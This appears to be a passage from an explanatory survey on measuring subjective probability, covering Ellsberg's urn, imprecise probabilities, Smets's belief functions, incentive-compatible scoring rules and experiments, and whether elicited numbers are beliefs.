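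If Ana's degree of belief is by definition the probability that her choices reveal, she has a degree of belief in red (1/3) and in black or yellow (2/3), but no degree of belief in black. The neighbour could easily miss this. Suppose he uses a wheel with 90 slots and finds that she is indifferent between betting on black and betting on 20 of the slots. He writes down 2/9 for black, and later 2/9 for yellow. He finds the problem only when he tests a bet on black or yellow and gets 2/3 instead of 4/9. He could then say that she believes in black to degree 2/9 and her beliefs break the laws of probability, or that she believes in it to degree 1/3 and dislikes betting on it.

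### Keeping one probability

*A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (Machina and Schmeidler, 1992) derived a single probability from choices without assuming expected utility. *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events* (Epstein and Zhang, 2000) describes this as a two-stage process. A person first uses her probabilities to turn each act into a lottery, so a bet on rain might become a 70 per cent chance of £100. She then ranks the lotteries, though not necessarily by expected utility.

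This resolves a problem named after the economist Maurice Allais. Someone might prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. If £0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires the utility of £3,000 to be more than 0.8 times the utility of £4,000, and the second requires it to be less. So no utilities fit both preferences, even if she has no doubts about the probabilities.

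It doesn't help with the urn. If Ana turned bets A and B into lotteries, each would give her some chance of the same £100, and she would pick the larger chance. Her choice of A would again imply that the probability of black is below 1/3, and her choice of D would imply that it is above 1/3.

Epstein and Zhang therefore give a person probabilities only for events she treats as unambiguous. Roughly, an event is ambiguous for her if changing the prize attached to it can reverse her preference between bets on two other events. Yellow is ambiguous for Ana because raising its prize from £0 to £100 switches her preference from the bet on red to the bet on black. So a person can have a probability for each of two events but none for both happening together. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in four colours, where 50 are red or blue and 50 are green or blue. She can give each of those pairs a probability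 of 1/2 but have none for blue, the colour they share, because she has no idea how many balls are blue.

### A range instead of a number

Another response is to represent Ana's belief by a set of probabilities. The survey *Imprecise Probabilities* mentions picturing the set as a group of avatars who each hold one of its probability functions. Suppose Ana thinks any number of black balls from 20 to 40 is reasonable. Her lowest probability for black is then 20/90, or about 0.22, and her highest is 40/90, or about 0.44. Her range for yellow is the same, because the black and yellow balls total 60.

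De Finetti asked for one price at which a person would either buy or sell. A cautious Ana has two prices. She will pay up to 22p for a ticket that pays £1 on black, and she won't sell one for less than 44p. Between those prices she doesn't trade. No bookmaker can trap her into a sure loss, because she makes only trades that are acceptable under every probability in her set. For a ticket on black or yellow, both her prices are 67p.

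If she also judges each bet by its lowest expected value, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, she makes the common choices. With a prize worth 1, the lowest expected value is 0.33 for bet A and 0.22 for B, so she chooses A. C is worth least when there are only 20 yellow balls, which gives 50 winning balls and a value of 0.56. D is worth 0.67, so she chooses D over C.

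Ellsberg had suggested a milder rule, a weighted average of the expected value on a person's best estimate and the lowest expected value she thinks reasonable. The weight depends on how much she trusts the estimate. Suppose Eve's best estimate is 30 black balls, she can't rule out any number from 0 to 60, and she gives her estimate a weight of 2/3:

Bet B: 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/9, or 0.22

Bet C: 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or 0.56

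These are exactly Ana's values, and the two women will also agree about every other bet on the urn. But Ana has a fairly narrow range of probabilities and looks only at the worst case, while Eve has the widest possible range and is less cautious. Ellsberg insisted that someone like Eve "does not actually expect the worst". So a set of probabilities can describe the common choices, but we can't tell from those choices which set a person has.

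A range can also come from imprecise measurement. The neighbour's lists of coin tosses gave him only a small interval for Ana's probability of rain, and more tosses would have narrowed it. Isaac Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, warns against confusing imprecise measurement with a belief that is itself indeterminate. If Ana's opinion about black really is a range, measuring it with a finer wheel won't narrow it.

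### Belief and decision weight

Another of Ellsberg's examples uses two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the proportion in the other. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but either way they would rather draw from the urn with known contents. Suppose Ana values a bet on either colour from the unknown urn as much as a 40 per cent chance of the prize.

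Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory allows for this by separating a probability from a decision weight, the number that multiplies the value of the prize. Ana's degree of belief in red can be 1/2 while her decision weight for it is only 0.4. Her weights for red and black add up to only 0.8, so unlike Dan's weights for the weather, they can't be mistaken for probabilities.

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, used this separation to measure beliefs. They assumed that a bet paying x if an event E occurs, and a smaller amount y otherwise, has the value

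f(P(E)) × U(x) + (1 − f(P(E))) × U(y)

where P is the person's belief, U is utility and f turns the belief into a weight. If she is indifferent between betting on red and on black from the unknown urn, the two events have equal weights. Since f always rises with P, they must also have equal probabilities, which have to be 1/2. The investigator doesn't need to know f or U.

In December 2012, researchers asked 82 students in Rotterdam to bet on the temperature there and in New York at 2 p.m. on 15 January. For each city, they looked for the temperature at which a student was equally willing to bet on "colder" or "warmer", which is her median, with a probability of 1/2 on either side. The average median was 2.6 degrees Celsius for Rotterdam and 0.2 for New York. Two more questions for each city measured the spread of the students' beliefs. The results were close to fifty years of weather records.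 A model with a separate weighting function fitted 45 of the students significantly better than expected utility did.

This method is practical, and it avoids comparing the weather with a wheel, where a dislike of ambiguity would lower the answer. But it assumes that a single P underlies the person's choices and that f treats both sides of the bet alike. Someone who thinks that anything from 40 to 60 of the balls are red, and who looks only at the worst case, would also be indifferent between the colours and value each bet at 0.4. The method would still give her a belief of 1/2. The formula also can't explain the three-colour urn if the same f applies to all four bets, because a larger weight would then always mean a larger probability. To explain it, we have to let f differ between events with known chances and events with unknown chances.

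Some economists call things other than P "beliefs." *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency* (Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, 2025) shows how to measure a person's utilities without knowing her beliefs. Its main condition is that if her bets on one event show that a sum of money is halfway in value between two others, her bets on a different event must show the same. The beliefs left after utilities are measured can be non-additive, so in this usage 0.4 could be Ana's belief in red.

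### Smets: one number for betting, another for believing

In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000), Philippe Smets separates a credal level, where a person holds beliefs, from a pignistic level, where she uses them to decide. ("Pignistic" comes from the Latin for a bet.) He accepts that a rational person needs probabilities when she decides, but argues that she constructs these betting probabilities for that purpose and that they are not her beliefs.

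Smets gives the example of a murder witness who says that the killer is a man. You think the witness has a 0.7 probability of being reliable, and you have no other reason to suspect a man rather than a woman. The usual calculation gives a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 that the killer is a man. Smets says that your belief should be only 0.7, because that is all the testimony supports. The other 0.3 supports neither sex, so your belief that the killer is a woman is 0, and the two beliefs needn't add up to 1. If you have to bet, Smets's rule splits the uncommitted 0.3 equally between the two sexes, so you bet as if the probability of a man were 0.85.

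This lets Smets represent someone who has no idea which of several statements is true. If three sheets of paper labelled A, B and C each have a sentence on them that you can't see, and you know only that exactly one of the sentences is true, you have no more reason to believe A than B or C. Smets adds that you have no more reason to believe "A or B" than C. Probabilities of 1/3 each would make "A or B" twice as likely as C, but Smets can give A, B, C and "A or B" a belief of 0 each.

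The difference can affect how you bet after you learn something new. Suppose the suspects are Phil, Tom and Mary. Smets's rule splits the 0.7 equally between the two men and the 0.3 equally among all three suspects, which gives Phil and Tom 0.45 each and Mary 0.10. Then you learn that Phil is innocent. If the betting probabilities were your beliefs, the ordinary rule for updating would raise Tom's probability to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. On Smets's theory, the whole 0.7 now supports Tom, and you split the 0.3 equally between him and Mary, so your betting probability for Tom is 0.85.

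For the three-colour urn, Smets would assign 1/3 to red and 2/3 to black and yellow together, without dividing it between them. Ana's belief in black is then 0, but her betting probability for black is 1/3, the same as for red, so she should be indifferent between A and B, and between C and D. Smets's theory gives a good reason to distinguish belief from betting probability, but without a further rule it doesn't predict what most people choose.

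### Does the size of the prize matter?

A person's probability for an event shouldn't depend on what she stands to win, which is the idea behind Savage's fourth axiom. In *Do Decision Makers Have Subjective Probabilities?*, Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame (2022) call this prize independence. They tested it online in 2020 with 1,441 Americans.

Each choice was between two boxes of 20 red and yellow balls. One was always the same "half-open" box, which showed 3 red and 7 yellow balls and hid the other 10, so it could hold anything from 3 to 13 red balls. The other box was fully open and had 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 red balls. A sensible person takes the half-open box when the open one has only 2 red balls and switches to the open box at some point as its number of red balls rises. Everyone made the seven choices three times, with prizes of $1, $5 and $20 for drawing red, and the researchers played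 out one of the 21 choices. To pass the test, a person had to make the same seven choices at every prize.

In the main experiment, only 33 per cent of 1,200 people passed. The researchers then excluded anyone who rushed, chose a box that was certain to be worse, or failed to switch exactly once in each list. Of the remaining 664 people, 53 per cent passed. In a separate group whom the recruiting platform rated as especially reliable, 53 per cent also passed. A final group, also rated as especially reliable, saw one pair of boxes at a time and chose for all three prizes before moving on, which made it easy to be consistent. After the same exclusions, 70 per cent of this group passed.

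Ronayne and colleagues conclude that about half of people don't have subjective probabilities. That may be too strong, because nobody answered the same list twice at the same prize, which would have shown how much answers vary by chance. If everyone had a fixed switching point but missed it by chance on about one list in five, only 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81, or 53 per cent, would give three matching answers. The researchers reply that people could see and correct all their answers, and that those who did well on questions about probability failed to give matching answers more often. This is good evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence against indecision, since someone who finds two boxes about equally good has no mistake to correct.

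The failures had no common direction. As the prize rose, some people switched to the open boxes sooner, about as many switched later, and others went back and forth. On average, people took the half-open box about 2.4 times in seven at every prize. This may be why Abdellaoui and colleagues found no effect when they cut their prize from €50 to €10. The average median for Rotterdam hardly moved, but individual students' medians could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. The students also gave somewhat different answers when asked the same question again.

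These failures give little support to any of the responses to Ellsberg. Machina and Schmeidler's theory requires prize independence. So does the worst-case rule, which values the half-open box at its lowest probability times the utility of the prize and an open box at its known probability times the same utility, so the prize cancels out. The same is true of decision weights and Smets's betting probabilities. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person who would trust her best estimate "if we were betting with pennies" but worry about the worst case when more was at stake. She would switch to the open boxes sooner as the prize rose. Some people did this, but just as many switched later. The smooth ambiguity model is flexible enough to fit every pattern in the data, so it doesn't predict any particular one.

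The people who passed may not have a single probability either. Someone who has a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the worst case in that range would make the same choices at $1, $5 and $20, and would still choose A and D from Ellsberg's urn.

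## Do different ways of asking people agree, and do people act on their answers?

Ronayne and colleagues showed that many people's choices changed with the prize, but couldn't tell which choices, if any, matched what the person believed. Researchers can't check a way of eliciting beliefs as they would check a thermometer against the known temperature of melting ice because, as Schlag and colleagues point out, they can't observe the true belief. They have to compare the answers with something else.

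Researchers often test a method of asking by using a known chance. If a researcher shows Ana a bag of 100 chips, 70 of them black, and asks how likely she is to draw a black one, the researcher can reasonably assume that she believes the chance is 0.7. But she may just repeat the number she was given, which tells us little about how she would report an opinion of her own. The researcher can make the task harder by drawing chips from one of two bags and asking her which bag they came from, but then a wrong answer might come from her arithmetic rather than from the method of asking.

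Comparing the answers with what happens is also an unreliable way to check them, because beliefs can be false, which is one of the main reasons for measuring them. Suppose Ben is 90 per cent sure of things that happen only 83 per cent of the time. He also values his winnings at their square root, so under the quadratic rule he reports about 0.83. His overconfidence and his caution cancel out, and he looks perfectly calibrated. If the researcher corrected for his caution, she would get 0.9, which is what he believes, but the correction would seem to have made the measurement worse.

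Researchers also check whether the probabilities people give for all the possible outcomes add up to 1, and whether people act on what they report. The first check assumes that the person's beliefs add up. If they don't, a good method should show it. The second assumes that we know what the person wanted, because otherwise we can't say that an action doesn't fit a belief.

The results conflict, which isn't surprising given such imperfect standards. Schlag and colleagues cite one study in which the quadratic rule gave answers closer to what happened than simply asking did, and another that found the opposite. Their one firm conclusion is that when methods disagree, they usually differ in the way we would expect if people are cautious with money.

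### One belief, two readings

Caution can distort answers in different directions. When Ana's degree of belief in rain was 0.8 and she valued her winnings at their square root, she reported about 0.74 under the quadratic rule. She can look much more confident if the neighbour offers her bets instead.

Andersen, Fountain and colleagues used a method that resembles ordinary gambling in *Eliciting Beliefs* (2009). A person faces nine bookmakers, who put the probability of an event at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and set their odds to match. She has to bet a fixed stake with each bookmaker, either on the event or against it, and the researchers then carry out one of the bets. If she values every pound equally, she bets on the event with each bookmaker who thinks it less likely than she does, and against it with the rest. The point where she switches shows roughly what probability she gives the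 event.

At the last bookmaker, £1 on rain returns £1.11 and £1 on dry weather returns £10. For someone who believes the probability of rain is 0.8, the expected returns are 89p and £2, so they bet on dry weather if they value every pound equally. Ana compares 0.8 × √1.11 = 0.84 with 0.2 × √10 = 0.63, and bets on rain. She would keep betting on rain until a bookmaker put its probability at about 0.94. So the neighbour concludes that her probability is above 0.9, although he got 0.74 from the quadratic rule.

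Under the quadratic rule, she can make her two possible payments more equal by moving her report towards one half. The bookmakers don't let her do this, and her more cautious option is the small win she thinks likely. If the neighbour knew about the square root, he could work back to 0.8 from her quadratic report and see that her bets were consistent with it.

Andersen and colleagues tried this kind of correction in 2006 with 25 students at the University of Central Florida. They estimated the students' attitudes to risk from 60 choices between lotteries with known chances. The students also bet on whether Donald Rumsfeld would resign as US defence secretary by the end of the year, whether Tiger Woods would win the US Open and whether Brazil would win the World Cup. Before correction, the average beliefs were 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46. The researchers called the corrected distribution of beliefs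 about Rumsfeld "strikingly different", and the other two distributions changed in a similar way.

Many of these students seemed to like risk, so their bets made them look less certain than the corrected figures did. Most people in such experiments are cautious, and 25 students is a small group for estimating both attitudes to risk and beliefs. The correction also depends on a theory of choice. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (2010), Andersen and colleagues corrected beliefs first under expected utility and then under a theory that also gives probabilities decision weights, and they report that each correction changed the estimated beliefs significantly. They had earlier described inferences about beliefs as "fragile", which seems fair.

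The dice-throw correction that Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) proposed in *A truth serum for non-bayesians* doesn't require a theory of choice. But many people reported exactly 0.5 for a range of chances, which made their answers hard to correct. If Ben says 0.5 whenever the chance is between 0.4 and 0.6, the researcher can't tell which belief in that range led him to report 0.5 for rain.

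Offerman and Palley (2016), in *Lossed in translation*, argue that loss aversion could produce these answers. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.5 earns 75p whatever happens. Any other report could earn more or less, and someone who minds losing a penny more than she enjoys gaining one may prefer the safe 75p. They designed a version of the rule to compensate for loss aversion, and Schlag and colleagues report that people who used it stated the known chances correctly.

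### Telling people how they will be paid

Researchers adopted the binarised rule, which rewards people with a chance of winning a fixed prize, because reporting honestly gives them the best chance of winning, however cautious they are with money. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people do report honestly under this rule.

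Their participants were students in Pittsburgh, about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds the computer selected a red or a blue urn, and the students knew the chance that it was red, for example 8 in 10. They first had to report how likely it was that the urn was red, so they only needed to repeat the number. They then saw two balls drawn from the urn, one at a time, and revised their answer after each. The prize for an answer was $8. The researchers told everyone that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but varied how much else they explained:

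| What the students learned about the payments | False reports, all chances | False reports when the chance wasn't 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for any report they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator that worked out the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

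A false report here is any first answer that differs from the stated chance. Students who saw the payments in full made about twice as many false reports as those who knew only that accuracy was best. The average false report in the full-information group was off by about 17 percentage points. When the stated chance was exactly 1/2, all four groups misreported between 20 and 25 per cent of the time.

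In the full-information group, false reports were more often too close to one half than too extreme. The payments may explain this. If the chance of red is 0.8, an honest report gives a 96 per cent chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36 per cent if it is blue. A report of 0.7 lowers the first figure to 91 per cent and raises the second to 51, so the student's overall chance falls only from 84 to 83 per cent. One student said he or she stuck to 50 per cent because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

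Mistakes in combining the two chances are unlikely to explain the misreporting. The calculator combined them for the students, who still misreported the uneven chances about twice as often as the group that saw no figures. Caution with money is also an unlikely explanation, because the students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who would misreport.

In another version, students were given no figures at the start but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. Danz and colleagues also showed 162 people a list of the payment pairs, with no mention of beliefs, and told them that the first of each pair would count with a chance of 20 or 30 per cent. Most failed to pick the pair that gave them the best overall chance of winning. So the false reports seem to come from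 how people respond to the payments rather than from misunderstanding the question about the urn.

The students who saw no figures may have only been copying a number from the screen, which would make them look honest without showing that they would report their own opinions faithfully. The later answers, given after students saw balls from the urn, partly address this concern because there was no number to copy. When the correct answer was between 0.15 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 0.85, students with full information said exactly 0.5 in 11.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.9 per cent for students without figures.

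Danz and colleagues then tried the two extremes on beliefs that nobody could look up. They ran a well-known experiment on gender and competition again, this time online, and analysed the answers of 142 students. Each student added up two-digit numbers, first for a fixed payment per sum and then in a tournament of four, and later chose between the two schemes. The students then reported how likely they were to have come first in the tournament. Among those who didn't see the payment figures, men put their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw them, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

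Men chose the tournament more often than women in both groups, but confidence seemed to explain part of the gap only in the group without the figures. Allowing for confidence reduced that group's gap from 26 percentage points to 15. In the group with the figures, the gap went from 36 points to 38.

The comparison shows that at least one of the two ways of asking distorted the students' answers, but it can't prove which answers were right, because we don't know what the students really believed about their rank. The answers given without figures look more trustworthy because they fit the results of the original experiment, which simply paid people $1 for guessing their rank correctly.

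Hiding how people are paid would be an odd solution, and Danz and colleagues are uneasy about it themselves. Researchers could instead do without the payments. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared simply asking people with two other methods, the binarised rule and one based on a random draw. They found that the theoretical advantages of those two methods didn't always produce better data. Schlag and colleagues think that simply asking works best when people are fresh, the question is easy and nobody has a reason to lie. They recommend payment for long or difficult tasks, where people might otherwise click through without thinking.

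### The same event in more words

Changing how people are paid for their answers doesn't help if their opinion depends on how the researcher describes the event. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported asking students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average answers were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73 per cent.

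Tversky and Koehler's explanation, called support theory, is that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. A description brings some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support, s. The judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "rain tomorrow" has a support of 7 for Ana, and "no rain" has a support of 3. She judges the probability of rain to be 7/(7 + 3), or 0.7. The neighbour then asks about "a first shower before noon or a first shower later", which is the same event. The longer description makes her think of morning fog and afternoon thunderstorms, and its two parts have supports of 4 and 5. Her answer rises to 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75. In the theory, spelling out the parts of an event can raise its support but never lower it.

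The neighbour can't use any scoring rule to decide whether to write down 0.70 or 0.75, because Ana may be honest both times. If one person held all four of the students' average opinions about causes of death, she would be incoherent in de Finetti's sense. A bookmaker could make 15p from her by trading £1 tickets, but his profit wouldn't show which of her numbers was her real opinion.

Schlag and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for answers that don't add up to 100 per cent. The beliefs themselves may not add up, or asking about a particular cause may temporarily make it seem more likely. They recommend on-screen sliders that force the answers to total 100 per cent, because these give every outcome equal prominence. The sliders are sensible if the question caused the problem, but if the beliefs themselves don't add up, the sliders hide that.

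The form of the answer may also matter. Schlag and colleagues cite a study in which people's answers were most consistent from one occasion to the next when they set the length of a bar, less consistent when they used a wheel, and least consistent when they gave a number. Another study found no difference between numbers, a wheel and odds. People who answered in frequencies, such as "7 times in 10", claimed complete certainty less often than people who gave probabilities.

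### Asking may change the belief

Ramsey saw in 1926 that offering a bet might change the opinion it was supposed to measure. He compared this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge in it and measuring the force on the charge. A large enough charge rearranges the other charges and so changes the field.

In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Rachel Croson had people play games in which the group earns the most if everyone cooperates, but each player earns more by not cooperating. In one game, players could put money into a common pool, which she increased and divided equally among them. They gave less when she first asked them to guess what the others would do. Thinking about the others may have made them notice that they could earn more by keeping their money.

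Other experiments don't show that asking people about their beliefs has a consistent effect on their choices. Schlag and colleagues report that it lowered contributions to a common pool in some experiments, raised them in others and made no difference in others. In one experiment, it made people less likely to choose an action that was worse than another whatever the other players did, which suggests that they understood the game better. In another, it drew their attention away from the size of the payoffs and made their decisions worse. Schlag and colleagues can only advise researchers to run some sessions without the question and compare the results.

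The order of the two tasks matters because acting first might change the answer. Someone who has kept all his money may say he expected the others to do the same, to justify himself to the experimenter or to himself. His report then matches his action only because he adjusted the report afterwards.

Payment can also connect the two tasks through hedging. Suppose Ana earns £1 from a game if her partner cooperates and nothing if he doesn't. She also earns up to £1 under the quadratic rule for reporting how likely he is to cooperate. She believes the probability is 0.6 and values her total winnings at their square root. If the report were her only source of money, she would cautiously report about 0.58. But the game already pays her £1 if he cooperates, so she does best to lower her report to about 0.50, which earns her more if he doesn't.

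Mariana Blanco and her co-authors looked for hedging in several games in 2010. They paid some people for both their action and their report, and others for only one of the two, chosen at random. In a simple coordination game, where the opportunity to hedge was obvious, a sizeable number of people did. Some players also chose their actions in response to the hedging they expected from others. The researchers found no such effect in a more complicated game, where one player moved after the other. In another experiment that Schlag and colleagues describe, some people could bet on a dice throw as well as report its probability. They bet more on the most likely events, but the probabilities they reported for those events were lower than those reported by people who couldn't bet.

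Paying for only one task, chosen at random, removes Ana's reason to hedge because she never receives both payments, so she would go back to saying 0.58. The researcher could also ask her about the average behaviour of other people's partners, which makes the two payments less closely connected. But someone who has noticed a chance to hedge may keep trying after it is gone, so Blanco and her co-authors suggest telling people when they have no reason to hedge.

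### Do people act on what they say?

If beliefs guide action, the probabilities Ana reports should help us predict what she does. Games are a convenient test because a player's best action usually depends on what she thinks her opponent will do. Ana's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given the probabilities she reported.

In a well-known 2002 study, Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter had pairs of people play 60 rounds of a game with two possible actions. Before each round, players reported how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. About 75 per cent of the players' choices were best responses to the beliefs they had reported.

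In 2008 Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker got a much less encouraging result. People played 14 different games once each, with three possible actions for each player, and on average failed to give a best response to their own reports in almost half of the games. Pedro Rey-Biel used ten games of the same size in a 2009 study and found that 67 per cent of actions were best responses.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because someone choosing at random would give a best response half the time with two actions but only a third of the time with three. Nyarko and Schotter's 75 per cent is halfway between chance (50 per cent) and 100, and Rey-Biel's 67 per cent is about halfway between chance (33 per cent) and 100. By this measure, players in the two studies acted on their reports about equally well. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players got only about three tenths of the way from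 chance to 100, so their result most needs explaining.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker think that people see a game differently when they choose an action and when they report a belief. A question about the opponent makes them look at the opponent's payoffs, which they seem to pay less attention to when they choose for themselves. If that is right, an honest report may not describe the belief behind the action. Tversky and Koehler found a similar effect with descriptions, where the question affects which considerations come to mind.

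Rey-Biel's games were simpler, and in some of them the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total, so one player could gain only if the other lost. In many other games, both players can end up better off. Suppose Ben says that his partner will probably cooperate, and then cooperates too, although he could earn more by taking advantage of his partner. His choice is not a best response in terms of money, but he may want to be fair. Schlag and colleagues knew of no comparison of elicitation methods in which researchers had seriously tried to measure such preferences, or people's attitudes to risk, before judging whether people's actions fitted their beliefs.

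Counting best responses also treats small and large mistakes alike. In the umbrella example, Ana should take the umbrella if her probability of rain is above 0.5. If she reports 0.52 and leaves it at home, she loses 0.2 units of utility by her own figures, because taking it is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4.8. If she reports 0.95, the same choice loses her 4.5. Each counts as one failure, but the first is much easier to explain, because her report could easily have been slightly too high.

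Even when actions and reports agree, the belief may not have caused the action, since people can adjust their reports to fit what they did. Some researchers have tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, which change what people expect without otherwise affecting what they do. Schlag and colleagues found tentative signs that reports and actions are more closely related when researchers pay for accurate reports. Payment might produce better reports, or it might make people think harder about the game.

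After their own experiments, Danz and colleagues wondered whether it is reasonable to assume that people hold exact probabilities. They suggest asking only for as much precision as the research needs. If a theory predicts that Ben will change his action when he thinks the chance of cooperation is above 30 per cent, the researcher can ask him whether it is above 30 per cent. The researcher can then pay him in a simpler way and give him more to lose from a wrong answer. His answer would be enough to test the theory, but we wouldn't learn whether he had a more exact belief.

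## Is a belief the same thing as the elicited number?

Researchers who adjust Ana's report to account for her caution with money assume that she has a belief for the adjustment to recover. Some people reject this assumption by saying that measurement defines belief, but that claim can mean quite different things.

An operationalist holds that a belief is whatever number the elicitation procedure returns. A functionalist holds that a belief is a state of a person that plays a certain role, such as making her willing to pay more for a ticket that pays out if it rains, and that we choose a scale for the belief's strength by looking at how it plays that role. Many economists treat a belief only as a convenient summary of choices. They say that Ana chooses as if she believed to degree 0.7 that it will rain, without asking whether anything in her head corresponds to that number.

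Suppose Ana believes in rain to degree 0.8 but reports about 0.74 under the quadratic rule. For the functionalist, her belief is 0.8 and her caution explains the lower report. The economist will also use 0.8 if it helps to predict her choices, without claiming that she actually has that degree of belief. The operationalist has to say that her belief, as measured by the quadratic rule, is about 0.74, so there is no gap between belief and report to explain.

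### If the reading is the belief

Percy Bridgman set out operationalism in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) and applied it to length. Surveyors measure a field with rods, and astronomers measure the distance to a star with light. Because these are different operations, he argued, "length" is strictly speaking two concepts, and each should have its own word.

The betting interpretation identifies Ana's degree of belief in rain with her fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, so once we know the price, there is nothing more to find out about how strongly she believes it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this "an instance of operationalism". The interpretation is attractive because it makes degrees of belief observable and measurable.

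Ana has opinions about the weather even when nobody is offering her a bet, so the betting interpretation has to be about what she would do if someone offered her one. But the offer can affect the answer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is quite confident that he won't buy any bets today. He would be foolish to pay even 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if he buys no bets today, because buying it would make it worthless. The betting interpretation therefore wrongly implies that he thinks he is very likely to buy a bet today.

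Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek made a more general objection in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). If temperature were defined as the reading on a certain thermometer, that thermometer could never be wrong. If it read 45 degrees because someone had left it on a radiator, the room would be at 45 degrees. Bets can also mismeasure belief. The owner of a football team who thinks her team has only a 0.3 chance of winning might still pay £50, out of loyalty, for a ticket that pays £100 if it wins. A puritan who disapproves of gambling won't buy or sell a ticket on rain at any price, so the betting interpretation gives him no degree of belief in rain, but he still takes an umbrella when the sky is black.

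An operationalist could reply that the elicited number is the belief only when the procedure is run under proper conditions, which exclude loyalty and religious scruples. But calling loyalty a distortion assumes that the owner has a belief apart from her bets, which the bets can misrepresent. We need some idea of what that belief is to decide which conditions are proper.

Another reply is to ask which odds a person judges to be fair, whether or not she would bet at them. The dissertation *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Justification of the Admissibility Requirement* (1988) takes roughly this route and calls its definition operational but not behaviouristic. This helps with the puritan, who can call 70p a fair price for a ticket he thinks it sinful to buy. However, a judgment that a price is fair is a state of mind, and we would have to ask him about it. The definition would no longer make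 belief observable, which was the main reason for adopting the betting interpretation.

Eriksson and Hájek also object that beliefs are supposed to explain bets. Ana pays 70p because she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely. If her belief is just a disposition to pay 70p, then she pays 70p because she is disposed to. We learn a little from this, as we do when we hear that a glass broke because it was fragile. But her belief about rain should also explain why she brings in the washing and why a dry morning surprises her, and a disposition to pay 70p for a ticket explains neither.

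De Finetti is the usual target of these objections, but it isn't clear that he held the view. Although he asked for an operational definition of probability, he wrote in the same discussion that we test a person's opinions through his decisions, and that we can observe the decisions but not, directly, the opinions. If so, opinions and decisions can't be the same thing. This supports Berkovitz's reading that de Finetti wanted a way to measure beliefs and wasn't saying what they are.

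### Choosing as if

The economists' reading avoids most of these problems because it leaves open what beliefs are. Milton Friedman, who helped popularize it, compared people to an expert billiard player who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry, although he hasn't.

According to Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) holds that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, and that a theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices. Two theories that imply the same choices are then the same theory. On this view, if we have only Ana's bets on the weather to go on, it makes no difference whether we say that she believes to degree 1/2 that it will rain and needs money more on wet days, or that she believes it to degree 2/3 and needs money equally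 on wet and dry days.

This is partly right. As a 2006 Econlib blog post notes, a study of the common cat can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, because they are about different things. Similarly, if an economist uses "belief" only to summarise choices, a psychologist can't refute him by showing that people have no probabilities in their heads. But the post criticises Gul and Pesendorfer for coming close to settling the whole dispute by definition.

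Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Similarly, an economist could accept choices as the only evidence and still hold that they are evidence of beliefs. Even the economists' term "revealed preference" suggests that choices reveal something other than themselves. Schipper adds in *How mindless is standard economics really?* (2009) that standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

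Dietrich and List also give a positive argument for treating beliefs as real, a view they call mentalism. The best theories of choice all contain something that plays the role of belief. In other sciences, when our best theory can't be true unless something exists, we provisionally accept that it exists, provided we have no separate reason to doubt the theory. Physicists accept electrons on this basis. If economics is a normal science, economists should do the same with beliefs.

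The argument is weakest in its exception for theories that we have reason to doubt. People's choices with Ellsberg's urn are one of the reasons to doubt expected utility theory. Dietrich and List could answer that its rivals contain beliefs too, and Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, observes that most of them are expected utility theory with a few additions. But the rivals differ on what the belief is. For the urn with unknown contents, Ana's belief in red is 0.5 according to some of them and 0.4 according to others. So the argument gives us good reason to think that something in Ana plays the role of belief, but weaker reason to think that it has any particular strength.

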